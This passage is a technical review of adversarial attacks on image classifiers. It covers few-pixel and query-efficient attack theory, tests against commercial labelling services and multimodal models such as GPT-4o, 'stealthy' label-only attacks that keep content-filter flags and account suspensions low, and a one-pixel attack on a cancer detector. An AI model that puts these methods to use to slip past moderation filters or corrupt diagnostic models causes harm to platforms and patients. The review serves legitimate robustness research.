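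The pixels' position may be a simpler explanation for the experiment's result, since successful pixels tended to be near the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, whereas a random pixel often lands in the background. A comparison with other pixels on the same object would have tested the receptive-field explanation better. The exhaustive MNIST search found clusters of vulnerable pixels, which confirms that neighbours share the weakness but doesn't explain why.

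### Changing only part of the picture

The linear model predicts how much more each pixel must change when the attacker can change only some of them. In the equal-weight example, an attacker limited to a random tenth of the pixels must change each one ten times as much, by 0.5 instead of 0.05.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this on real networks in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They let a white-box attack change only a random subset of each picture's colour values. On ResNet-50, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack's success rate fell markedly only when it could change less than about 10% of the values.

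The results for different subset sizes fell on nearly the same curve when they plotted success against

ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here the attacker can change *k* of the picture's *d* values, and ε limits the Lp size of the change. For L∞ size, q is 1, so an attacker who can change only a tenth of the values needs ten times the limit. For L2 size, q is 2, and the same attacker needs only √10 (about 3.2) times the limit. The same pattern appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula comes from a linear model, and its close fit to three real networks is good evidence for the linear account, at least for changes spread over many values.

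The L∞ version of the formula also shows that changing an average pixel alone can't fool a network. An attacker who changed only one of ResNet-50's 150,528 input values would have to change it by 150,528 times the usual limit, which is far beyond the range of values a pixel can take. Single-pixel attacks therefore depend on finding pixels that affect the output much more than average.

The closest case to the single-pixel rule is a limit on L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. Under this limit, the best attack on a linear model puts the whole change into the value with the largest weight. The formula doesn't hold here, because the largest weight in a subset doesn't shrink in proportion to the subset's size. Assuming normally distributed weights, Godfrey and colleagues estimated that the largest weight in a random tenth of an MNIST picture is about 77% of the largest in the whole picture.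 The estimate matched the MNIST results only partly, and the attack seems to have worked poorly under this limit on the larger datasets.

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, asked how many values an attacker must change to reach any chosen class. They considered networks that are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. Their argument constructs the change step by step:

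1. Take any picture of the target class, and follow the network's scores along the straight line from the original picture to it. This gives a path of scores that ends in the target class.
2. Choose as many input values as there are classes, and freeze all the others.
3. Within the current region, solve the linear equations for the changes to the chosen values that move the scores along the path.
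4. At the edge of the region, solve the new equations and continue to the end of the path.

The attack may change the chosen values thousands of times, but it never changes any others, so the L0 size never grows. One extra value helps when the path gets stuck at the edge of a region. About 11 values should therefore be enough for ten classes.

The method made a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy classify a 7 as every other digit by altering the same 11 pixels. It found no way to do this with 10 pixels. The success with 11 supports the argument, but the failure with 10 is only weak evidence that 10 are too few, since another method might have succeeded.

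The argument assumes that pixel values can grow without limit. In real pictures they can't, which offers some protection. Without that limit, any pixel with a non-zero weight could change the label of a two-class linear model by itself. The method also reproduces every score of the target picture, which an attacker doesn't need. For 1,000 classes, it suggests changing about 1,000 values, but when any wrong class would do, Sparse-RS fooled ImageNet networks on nearly all pictures by changing 50 pixels, or 150 values. Shamir and colleagues also didn't rule out that the steps could keep shrinking and never reach the target.

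### Why random noise does so little

A small adversarial change can exist and still be hard to find by chance. In the equal-weight example, moving every pixel by 0.05 in the right direction lowers the margin by 0.5. If the attacker picks each direction by coin toss, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by only 0.01 × 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 0.016, which is smaller by a factor of √1,000, or about 32.

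The same ratio applies to any flat boundary. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with the gradient, so the attacker must move about √d times as far to reach the boundary as along the gradient. For CIFAR-10, *d* is 3,072 and √d is about 55. If a change of 0.6 brightness steps per value is enough to reach the nearest boundary, random noise needs about 33 steps per value.

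A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to almost every picture. In Byun and colleagues' tests, for example, noise of about 5 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general version in *Robustness of classifiers*. If an attacker can search only a random *m*-dimensional subspace of the *d*-dimensional input space, the shortest successful change is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space. With 1% of the dimensions, it is about ten times as long. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 pictures each, and with 1% of the dimensions, the average ratio was within 10% of the formula's value.

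For a single random direction, the theorem is much less precise. With the illustrative settings and two classes, at least 70% of directions reach the boundary at between 0.3√d and 33√d times the shortest distance to it. The theorem also assumes that the boundary is smooth and nearly flat, because a random line travels so far that even a slight bend makes a difference. At those settings on CIFAR-10, the version for curved boundaries requires a radius of curvature about 17 million times the shortest distance to the boundary. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the requirement falls to about 1,200 times.

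Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of real boundaries and found them nearly flat, but they couldn't measure the curvature in every direction. Many networks' boundaries also have slight kinks, which a theorem about smooth surfaces doesn't cover. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles, so a random line can leave one face and hit another long before it reaches √d times the shortest distance to the boundary.

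### A longer change for fewer queries

The √(d/m) rule also explains why an attacker can use far fewer queries than there are input values. Measuring the score's slope in *m* random directions takes about 2*m* queries, and the attacker can then use these slopes to find the best change within those directions. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, using 1% of the dimensions takes about 3,000 queries and gives a change about ten times as long as the shortest one.

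Few queries are often enough because the boundary is so close that a change much longer than necessary can still be small. The Boundary Attack's median change on ResNet-50 was about 0.08 brightness steps per value, and ten times that is still less than one step.

SimBA's results allow a rough check. SimBA skips the measurement and takes a step of fixed length whenever the step helps. If the weights are normally distributed, *T* successful steps give a change about 1.25√(d/T) times as long as the shortest one. SimBA's mean L2 size of 3.98 on ResNet-50 corresponds to about 400 successful steps, so its change should be 24 times as long as the shortest. The measured change was about 32 times as long as the Boundary Attack's median change on another ResNet-50, which is a close match for two separate experiments.

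Attacks that use prior knowledge of the gradient, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, can do better than random directions.

### Guarantees for attacks that read scores

The general theory of zeroth-order optimisation is less optimistic. In *d* dimensions, a search along random directions needs about *d* times as many steps as one that follows the gradient. For a smooth function, the best step along a direction lowers the value by an amount proportional to the squared slope in that direction, and the squared slope along a random direction is on average 1/*d* of that along the gradient.

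Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that their random-direction methods usually need at most about *d* times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where *d* is the number of variables. For CIFAR-10, matching one gradient step would take at most about 3,072 steps, each with two queries.

Attacks often finish sooner because they can stop as soon as the margin is negative, without reaching a minimum. They can also take longer steps than the theorem's worst case allows while the score is nearly linear.

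The guarantee of reaching the minimum also requires a convex function. A network's margin can have many local minima, and for smooth non-convex functions, the corresponding theorems guarantee only a point where the slope is close to zero. The correct class may still have the highest score at that point. A tree ensemble's slope is zero almost everywhere, so the starting input will almost always meet this condition before the attack begins.

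### Guarantees for attacks that read only the label

The theory of label-only attacks predates most work on image networks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied an attacker who wants to get a message past a spam filter with as few changes as possible. They proved that if the filter is linear and its inputs can take any value, the number of queries needed to find a change close to the smallest one that works grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, *d*. Polynomial growth, such as *d*², is far slower than exponential growth, such as 2ᵈ.

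An attacker can use binary search to find points on a classifier's decision boundary. In two dimensions, a linear boundary is a straight line, so two points determine it. In *d* dimensions, *d* suitable points are enough. At ten queries per point, an attacker would need about 31,000 queries to find the entire boundary of a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, and could then calculate the best change to any picture.

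For inputs whose features are either on or off, Lowd and Meek gave an attack guaranteed to change at most twice as many features as necessary. Of their results, this is the closest to a few-pixel attack, with black and white pixels in place of words.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to curved boundaries. It assumes that the inputs of one of the two classes form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them stays in the class. When changes are measured by their L1 size, a polynomial number of queries is again enough to find a change close to the smallest that works, and the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary.

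Neither assumption holds for networks and trees in general. In the earlier two-value example, where label-only attacks got stuck in a corner at (0.2, 0.2), the tree's correct-label and wrong-label regions are both non-convex. The wrong-label region isn't convex because it contains the points (0.21, 0.21) and (0.26, 0) but not the point halfway between them.

HopSkipJump's theorem requires only that the gradient changes gradually near the boundary, but it covers the accuracy of a single direction estimate, not the whole search.

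The bound that Liu and colleagues derived for guessing sign patterns at random grows exponentially with *d*. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, it has more than 600 digits.

For searches such as RayS, which build on each successful flip, they proved that the final pattern's agreement with the gradient's signs (the number of matches minus the number of mismatches) is at least

(‖∇L‖₁ / G) × (1 − ϖ)

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, G is an upper limit on each of them, and ϖ is the total relative error from choosing less useful blocks to flip. If the gradient's values are normally distributed and ϖ is zero, the theorem guarantees about 59% correct signs on ImageNet. That would often be enough, because in *Prior Convictions* a step with about 60% correct signs left most ImageNet pictures misclassified. But the theorem doesn't limit ϖ, and it guarantees nothing if ϖ reaches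 1. It also assumes a well-behaved gradient, which trees don't have.

### When an attacker must make many queries

All of these guarantees give a sufficient number of queries, but a defender would like to know the minimum needed. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies this minimum for several models. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about how the model was trained except the training examples. After the queries, the attacker must have a plan for changing every input, and the plan must cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could.

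Their main theorem uses a counting argument. If the model gives one of two labels, *q* queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q plans. If each plan works against only one in a million of the models that training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to find a plan that works. A decision boundary that varies more from one training set to another takes more queries to attack.

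They applied this to a nearest-neighbour classifier in two dimensions, with the two classes on parallel line segments. The boundary zigzags between the segments, and each part depends only on the training points nearby. An attacker who wants to cause nearly as many errors as a white-box attacker therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training points. If the boundary were a straight line, two binary searches would be enough for a training set of any size.

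Głuch and Urbanke studied a simple type of neural network that separates two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. They derived a lower bound proportional to *d* on the number of queries an attack needs, but proved it only for a simplified model of where the network makes errors. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They expect about *d*² queries to be enough because the network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about *d*² numbers to describe.

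Attacks can fool a network with a few dozen queries despite these bounds, because they need to fool it on only one picture, while the theorems concern a plan for all pictures. Even against the nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker with a single target could find the boundary in about ten queries by searching along the line from the target to a point of the other class.

By another of their theorems, if a model has error rate δ on ordinary inputs and η under the best white-box attack, an attacker needs at least log₂(η/3Cδ) queries. The constant C is 1 at best, when errors are equally likely everywhere near the data. One network in the sphere experiments had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary inputs and about one half under attack, which gives a minimum of only 64 queries. For a model with 1% errors that an attacker can fool on every picture, the minimum is 5.

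Ordinary image networks probably don't meet the theorem's condition, which is that errors fall in unpredictable places when the model is trained on new data. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on separate data, so the networks' weak spots are partly predictable.

### Differential evolution without a guarantee

Differential evolution has no comparable guarantee for the single-pixel search. Su and colleagues call it a metaheuristic, a general search strategy that tends to work well in practice. The score can jump when the pixel's column or row changes by one, so theorems about smooth functions don't apply. The search can also stall permanently if all 400 candidates gather at the same point, because every difference between them is then zero and every child is a copy of its parents.

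The experiment with adjacent pixels suggests why DE still does well. Moving a successful change to an adjacent pixel worked 7 to 10 times as often as moving it to a random one. Vargas and Su didn't test whether candidates that lower the score without succeeding are also surrounded by similar ones. If they are, small steps from a good candidate are better than new random guesses.

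## Tests on commercial services and in medical imaging

Since 2016, researchers have also tested attacks on commercial services, often with only a few images. The attacker usually doesn't know the full list of classes these services use.

### The first tests, 2016 to 2019

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked digit classifiers on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST training pictures themselves, and each service trained a model automatically. The attack used only the labels the services returned. They submitted 100 or 150 digits and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then altered the digits in the directions that changed the surrogate's output fastest and submitted these variants too, doubling the collection each round. Finally, they attacked the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method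 and sent the resulting pictures to the service.

Two tests from 2018 targeted models that companies had trained on their own data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only a few labels. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities.

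| Target | Pictures | Queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind digit model, 150 MNIST digits to start | 10,000 | 9,600* | 84.24% misclassified |
| MetaMind digit model, 100 handmade digits to start | 10,000 | 6,400 | 78.72% misclassified |
| Amazon digit model | 10,000 | 800 | 96.19% misclassified |
| Google digit model | 10,000 | 800 | 88.94% misclassified |
| Google Cloud Vision | 1 shown | Not reported | Skiers labelled "dog" |
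| Clarifai brand model | 5 shown | Not reported | All 5 misidentified |
| Clarifai celebrity model | 5 shown | Not reported | All 5 misidentified |

\* Calculated from the paper's formula, which doubles the starting set six times.

These results are old, and Google has since replaced the prediction service in the fourth row. Only the digit tests used enough pictures for a meaningful success rate, but their targets were simple models that the researchers had set up themselves, such as a logistic regression on Amazon's service. The attacks could change every pixel by up to 76 of 255 brightness steps, and the success rates include the 5% to 8% of digits that the models got wrong even without an attack.

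The Google Cloud Vision test was closer to a real attack. It started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final picture differed from the original photograph of the skiers by up to 25 brightness steps in each color value. The service still correctly returned "snow" and "winter", but it returned no label for skiing.

Brendel and colleagues found Clarifai's models harder to fool than laboratory networks. A few changes were as small as those in the laboratory, but for most, the typical change was about 8 to 25 brightness steps per value, which left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures. The researchers chose pictures with clearly visible logos or faces. Even if they had chosen at random, five successes in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about one half.

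Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested filters for forbidden content on five cloud platforms. Their "single-pixel" attack changed many pixels, because changing one was usually not enough in a high-resolution picture. Its success rate ranged from 8% to 96% depending on the filter. Ordinary image processing, with no search for weak points, succeeded almost every time. A high success rate against a service is therefore weak evidence that a search is good, unless the researchers also report how well cruder changes worked.

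### Recent tests that query the service

Liu and colleagues tested their label-only DPAttack on four commercial image labellers and used about 10 to 20 queries, fewer than the median of 36 in their laboratory test on ResNet-50. An untargeted attack on a commercial labeller therefore no longer has to take many queries.

Wang and colleagues tested GreedyPixel on two commercial services with a limit of 400 queries, which let the attack try at most 50 pixels. They report that the services' confidence fell, but not how often the label changed. A service's confidence in the correct label could drop from 95% to 70%, for example, and it would still give the right answer.

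*DP-TRAE* (2025) used a surrogate to make an initial change to each picture, then refined it with queries. It counted an attack on a Baidu service as a success if it made the service's top three categories wrong. The attack succeeded on 92% of 50 pictures, compatible with a true rate of about 81% to 97%. Many of the pictures fooled the service before the queries ran out, which the paper attributes to the surrogate. The result therefore doesn't show how well queries alone would have worked.

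### Recent tests that only transfer

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested nine transfer attacks on image-labelling services from four Chinese companies. Unlike many such tests, it also measured the services' accuracy on the unaltered pictures, which averaged only 60.28%.

Before any attack, the services mislabelled almost 40% of the pictures. After GRA, one of the older attacks in the comparison, they labelled 22.90% correctly. If the pictures they had first mislabelled stayed wrong, GRA fooled them on 62% of those they had labelled correctly. The total error rate of 77% would also include the earlier mistakes. The paper's own attack lowered accuracy further.

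*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attacked a Baidu service that recognises more than 100,000 categories. With so many categories, a wrong top label can mean little, so the paper also used a stricter test that required the correct label to be absent from the top five. On 60 pictures, its attack beat the others by at least five percentage points, or three pictures, in both tests.

Recent tests on commercial models that read both images and text have also relied on transfer. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) used Florence-2, an openly available model, to alter pictures of cats, and OpenAI's GPT-4V then identified the animals as dogs. The demonstration was preliminary, with a few examples and no success rate.

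*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. It reports that plain transfer works less well on closed commercial models because they differ more from the surrogates, so for these targets it used several surrogates together and varied the images while preparing the attack. Its method did better than the others on all three models.

*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 4.5 with yes-or-no questions about altered pictures. Its attack had the highest success rate of several attacks on every model, but that doesn't mean it usually works. A model that guessed at random would get half of these questions wrong even without an attack.

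The highest claimed success rate, over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, is in the title of a 2025 paper that *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites. Success rates for these models are hard to compare because free-text answers have no fixed list of classes, so each research group has to decide what counts as wrong.

### Why the query count can mislead

Papernot and colleagues built a surrogate for Amazon's model with 800 queries, then used it to make 10,000 adversarial pictures. Counting the final submission of each picture, the attack averaged about 1.08 queries per picture. An attacker with a single target would still need all 800 queries first. Transfer attacks have a query count of zero, but the attacker has to find suitable surrogates and can't correct a failure.

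The money and time each query takes also depend on the service's fees and rate limits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports laboratory tests in which targeted attacks took a median of 49,624 queries when the attacker saw only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. Clarifai then charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so these attacks would have cost about $113 and $6,500 per picture. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists rate limits on commercial face services from 20 requests a minute to 100 a second. An attack of 49,624 queries would take 41 hours at the lowest limit and 8 minutes at the highest.

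The total also ignores what happens when a query looks harmful. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider a filter that blocks forbidden pictures. A harmless upload costs the attacker almost nothing, but one that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They therefore calculate the cost as

cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged)

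Bisection does poorly by this measure because the filter flags about half of its queries. An attacker can instead start on the unflagged side and move towards the original in steps of a thousandth of the search range. This may take 1,000 queries instead of about ten, but the filter flags only the last one. As a compromise, the attacker can take about 32 large steps and then 32 small ones, which requires at most 64 queries, two of them flagged.

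Debenedetti and colleagues used this principle to build "stealthy" versions of existing label-only attacks. They treated a query as flagged if the network gave it the picture's original class. The table gives the median number of queries needed on ResNet-50 to reduce the median change to an L2 size of 10 or an L∞ size of 8/255.

| Attack | Measure | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
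| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| Stealthy OPT | L2 | About 1.7 million* | 686 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | L2 | About 1.1 million* | About 610* |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 |
| Stealthy RayS | L∞ | About 390* | About 103* |

\* Calculated from the ratios in the paper.

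Counting flagged queries does not change the order of the original attacks, but the order does change when the redesigned attacks are included. OPT was the worst of the four L2 attacks, but its stealthy version is flagged less often than ordinary HopSkipJump.

Stealthy attacks reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much more a flagged query costs the attacker. Stealthy HopSkipJump saves about 340 flagged queries but adds about 1.1 million unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 from the published rules of two social networks, so stealthy HopSkipJump may or may not be worthwhile. Stealthy RayS adds fewer than two unflagged queries for each flagged one it saves, so it is almost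 certainly worthwhile at those ratios.

They also tested RayS on an unnamed commercial detector of explicit images. They used 200 pictures, whereas earlier label-only tests on commercial systems had used three to five. The ordinary version needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps, and the detector flagged 172 of those queries. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, the attacker would use up about 25 accounts with the ordinary version and 12 with the stealthy one.

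The changes were noticeable and four times as large as in the laboratory. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute their size to the image file format, in which RayS can't detect an improvement smaller than one brightness step.

Two later papers question whether the stealthy attacks are practical. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries also cost something, and that an attack can make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

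Score-based attacks do even worse by that standard, because they start from the original picture and the filter flags almost every query until the attack succeeds. A full run of Su and colleagues' single-pixel search could produce 40,400 flagged queries.

### What real attackers do

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection systems and adds that the most practical attacks on them are simple, blind changes that require no queries or knowledge of the model.

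Taken literally, the title doesn't rule out black-box attacks, many of which never compute a gradient. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none exist, since a filter's operator may never notice a successful evasion. The stronger argument is that an attacker has little reason to submit thousands of queries when ordinary image processing gets past a content filter, as it did in 2019.

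Debenedetti and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yuan, Tang and colleagues of real adversarial images used for illicit online promotion. The study shows that people alter pictures to get past filters for gain, but not that they use query-based searches like those tested in the laboratory.

Lists of "real-world" attacks can mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed public cases, most from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of the paper's categories consists of attacks by academics, some on live services, where it was unclear who would want to carry them out in practice.

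In the tests on commercial services, particular pictures fooled particular systems, which is enough to show that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe. The tests don't measure how likely an attack is. That would require data on how often people try, how often the operator stops them, and whether an easier method would have worked just as well. Operators are best placed to collect this data.

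### A single pixel in a breast-cancer image

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) applied the single-pixel search to IBM's open-source breast-cancer detector, which scores tissue images from 0 (normal) to 1 (containing mitosis, or cell division). They attacked their own copy of the detector rather than a hospital's system, and read only its scores.

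The images were 64 × 64-pixel patches of microscope slides. To focus on clear cases, the researchers used mitosis images that scored at least 0.9 and normal images that scored at most 0.1. The search used differential evolution with 200 candidates and up to 100 generations. An attack succeeded if it moved the score across 0.5.

| | Mitosis made to look normal | Normal made to look like mitosis |
|---|---|---|
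| Pictures tried | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped at once | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Reported successes | 3,407 | 173 |
| Success rate in the paper | 91% | 84% |
| Share of all pictures tried | 64% | 0.2% |

The paper's percentages leave out every search that stopped after the first population. The software stopped when the candidates' scores were almost equal, which usually meant that no pixel had made much difference. These attacks failed, so the bottom row is the better measure. By that measure, the search could often hide a mitosis but could almost never create a false one. Lowering the stopping threshold didn't help.

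Even the figure of 173 is doubtful. The paper gives a median score of 0.31 after the 205 searches that continued, but if 173 of them had passed 0.5, the median would be above 0.5. The scores would make more sense if 173 attacks had failed and 32 had succeeded.

Hiding a mitosis could make a tumour look less active than it is, while adding a false one could make it look more active. But the experiment changed the score of only one small piece of tissue at a time. A slide contains many pieces, and a diagnosis based on all of them might change only if the attacker altered a pixel in each of several pieces. The paper did not test its claim that one pixel can reverse the diagnosis from a whole slide.

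The altered pixel was also visible. In 2,214 of the attacks that hid a mitosis, it was pure yellow, which stands out against dark tissue. Korpihalkola and colleagues call it "somewhat prominent" and expect the attack to be easy to defend against. The review by Morshed and colleagues lists a later version by the same group that also optimises the pixel's colour.

### Whether an attacker can control a stored pixel

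The medical attack requires someone to alter the image after the microscope scans it and before the model reads it. The researchers used PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly, so the change would survive storage. But anyone who can alter the file could also replace the whole image, and someone with access to the hospital's records might change the diagnosis directly. Changing a single pixel would have an advantage mainly if staff compared images by eye, because they might overlook it.

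Shrinking a picture by averaging its pixels weakens a single-pixel change. Halving the width and height averages each two-by-two block of pixels, so a change of 200 brightness steps becomes 50. Shrinking both by a factor of eight reduces the change to about 3 steps.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 waves and rounds the strength of each wave. Changing one pixel by 150 steps changes the strength of each wave by about 19 units on average. Strong compression rounds the finest waves much more coarsely than that, so it removes part of the change and spreads the rest over the block. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compared attacks that use scores, including SimBA and the Square Attack, on surviving compression, avoiding detection and staying invisible. It found that existing attacks did well on some of these only by doing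 worse on others.

An attacker who queries a service can partly get around its resizing or compression. The service processes every query in the same way, so the attacker can learn from its answers which changes survive. The attacker may need to alter a larger group of pixels to get the effect of changing one. Querying doesn't help if the service processes the final picture differently from the earlier queries.

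Attacks are much harder to carry out through a camera. Morshed and colleagues list traffic signs among the targets of single-pixel attacks, but an attacker who can't edit the stored photograph has to mark the sign itself. A painted dot covers more pixels as the car approaches, and the lens blurs it into its surroundings. Most colour cameras also measure only one of red, green and blue at each point and estimate the other two from neighbouring points, so an isolated dot can't reliably produce a chosen colour in a single chosen pixel. Even the much larger strokes used by Gupta and colleagues had their success rate fall by more than half when viewed through a phone camera.
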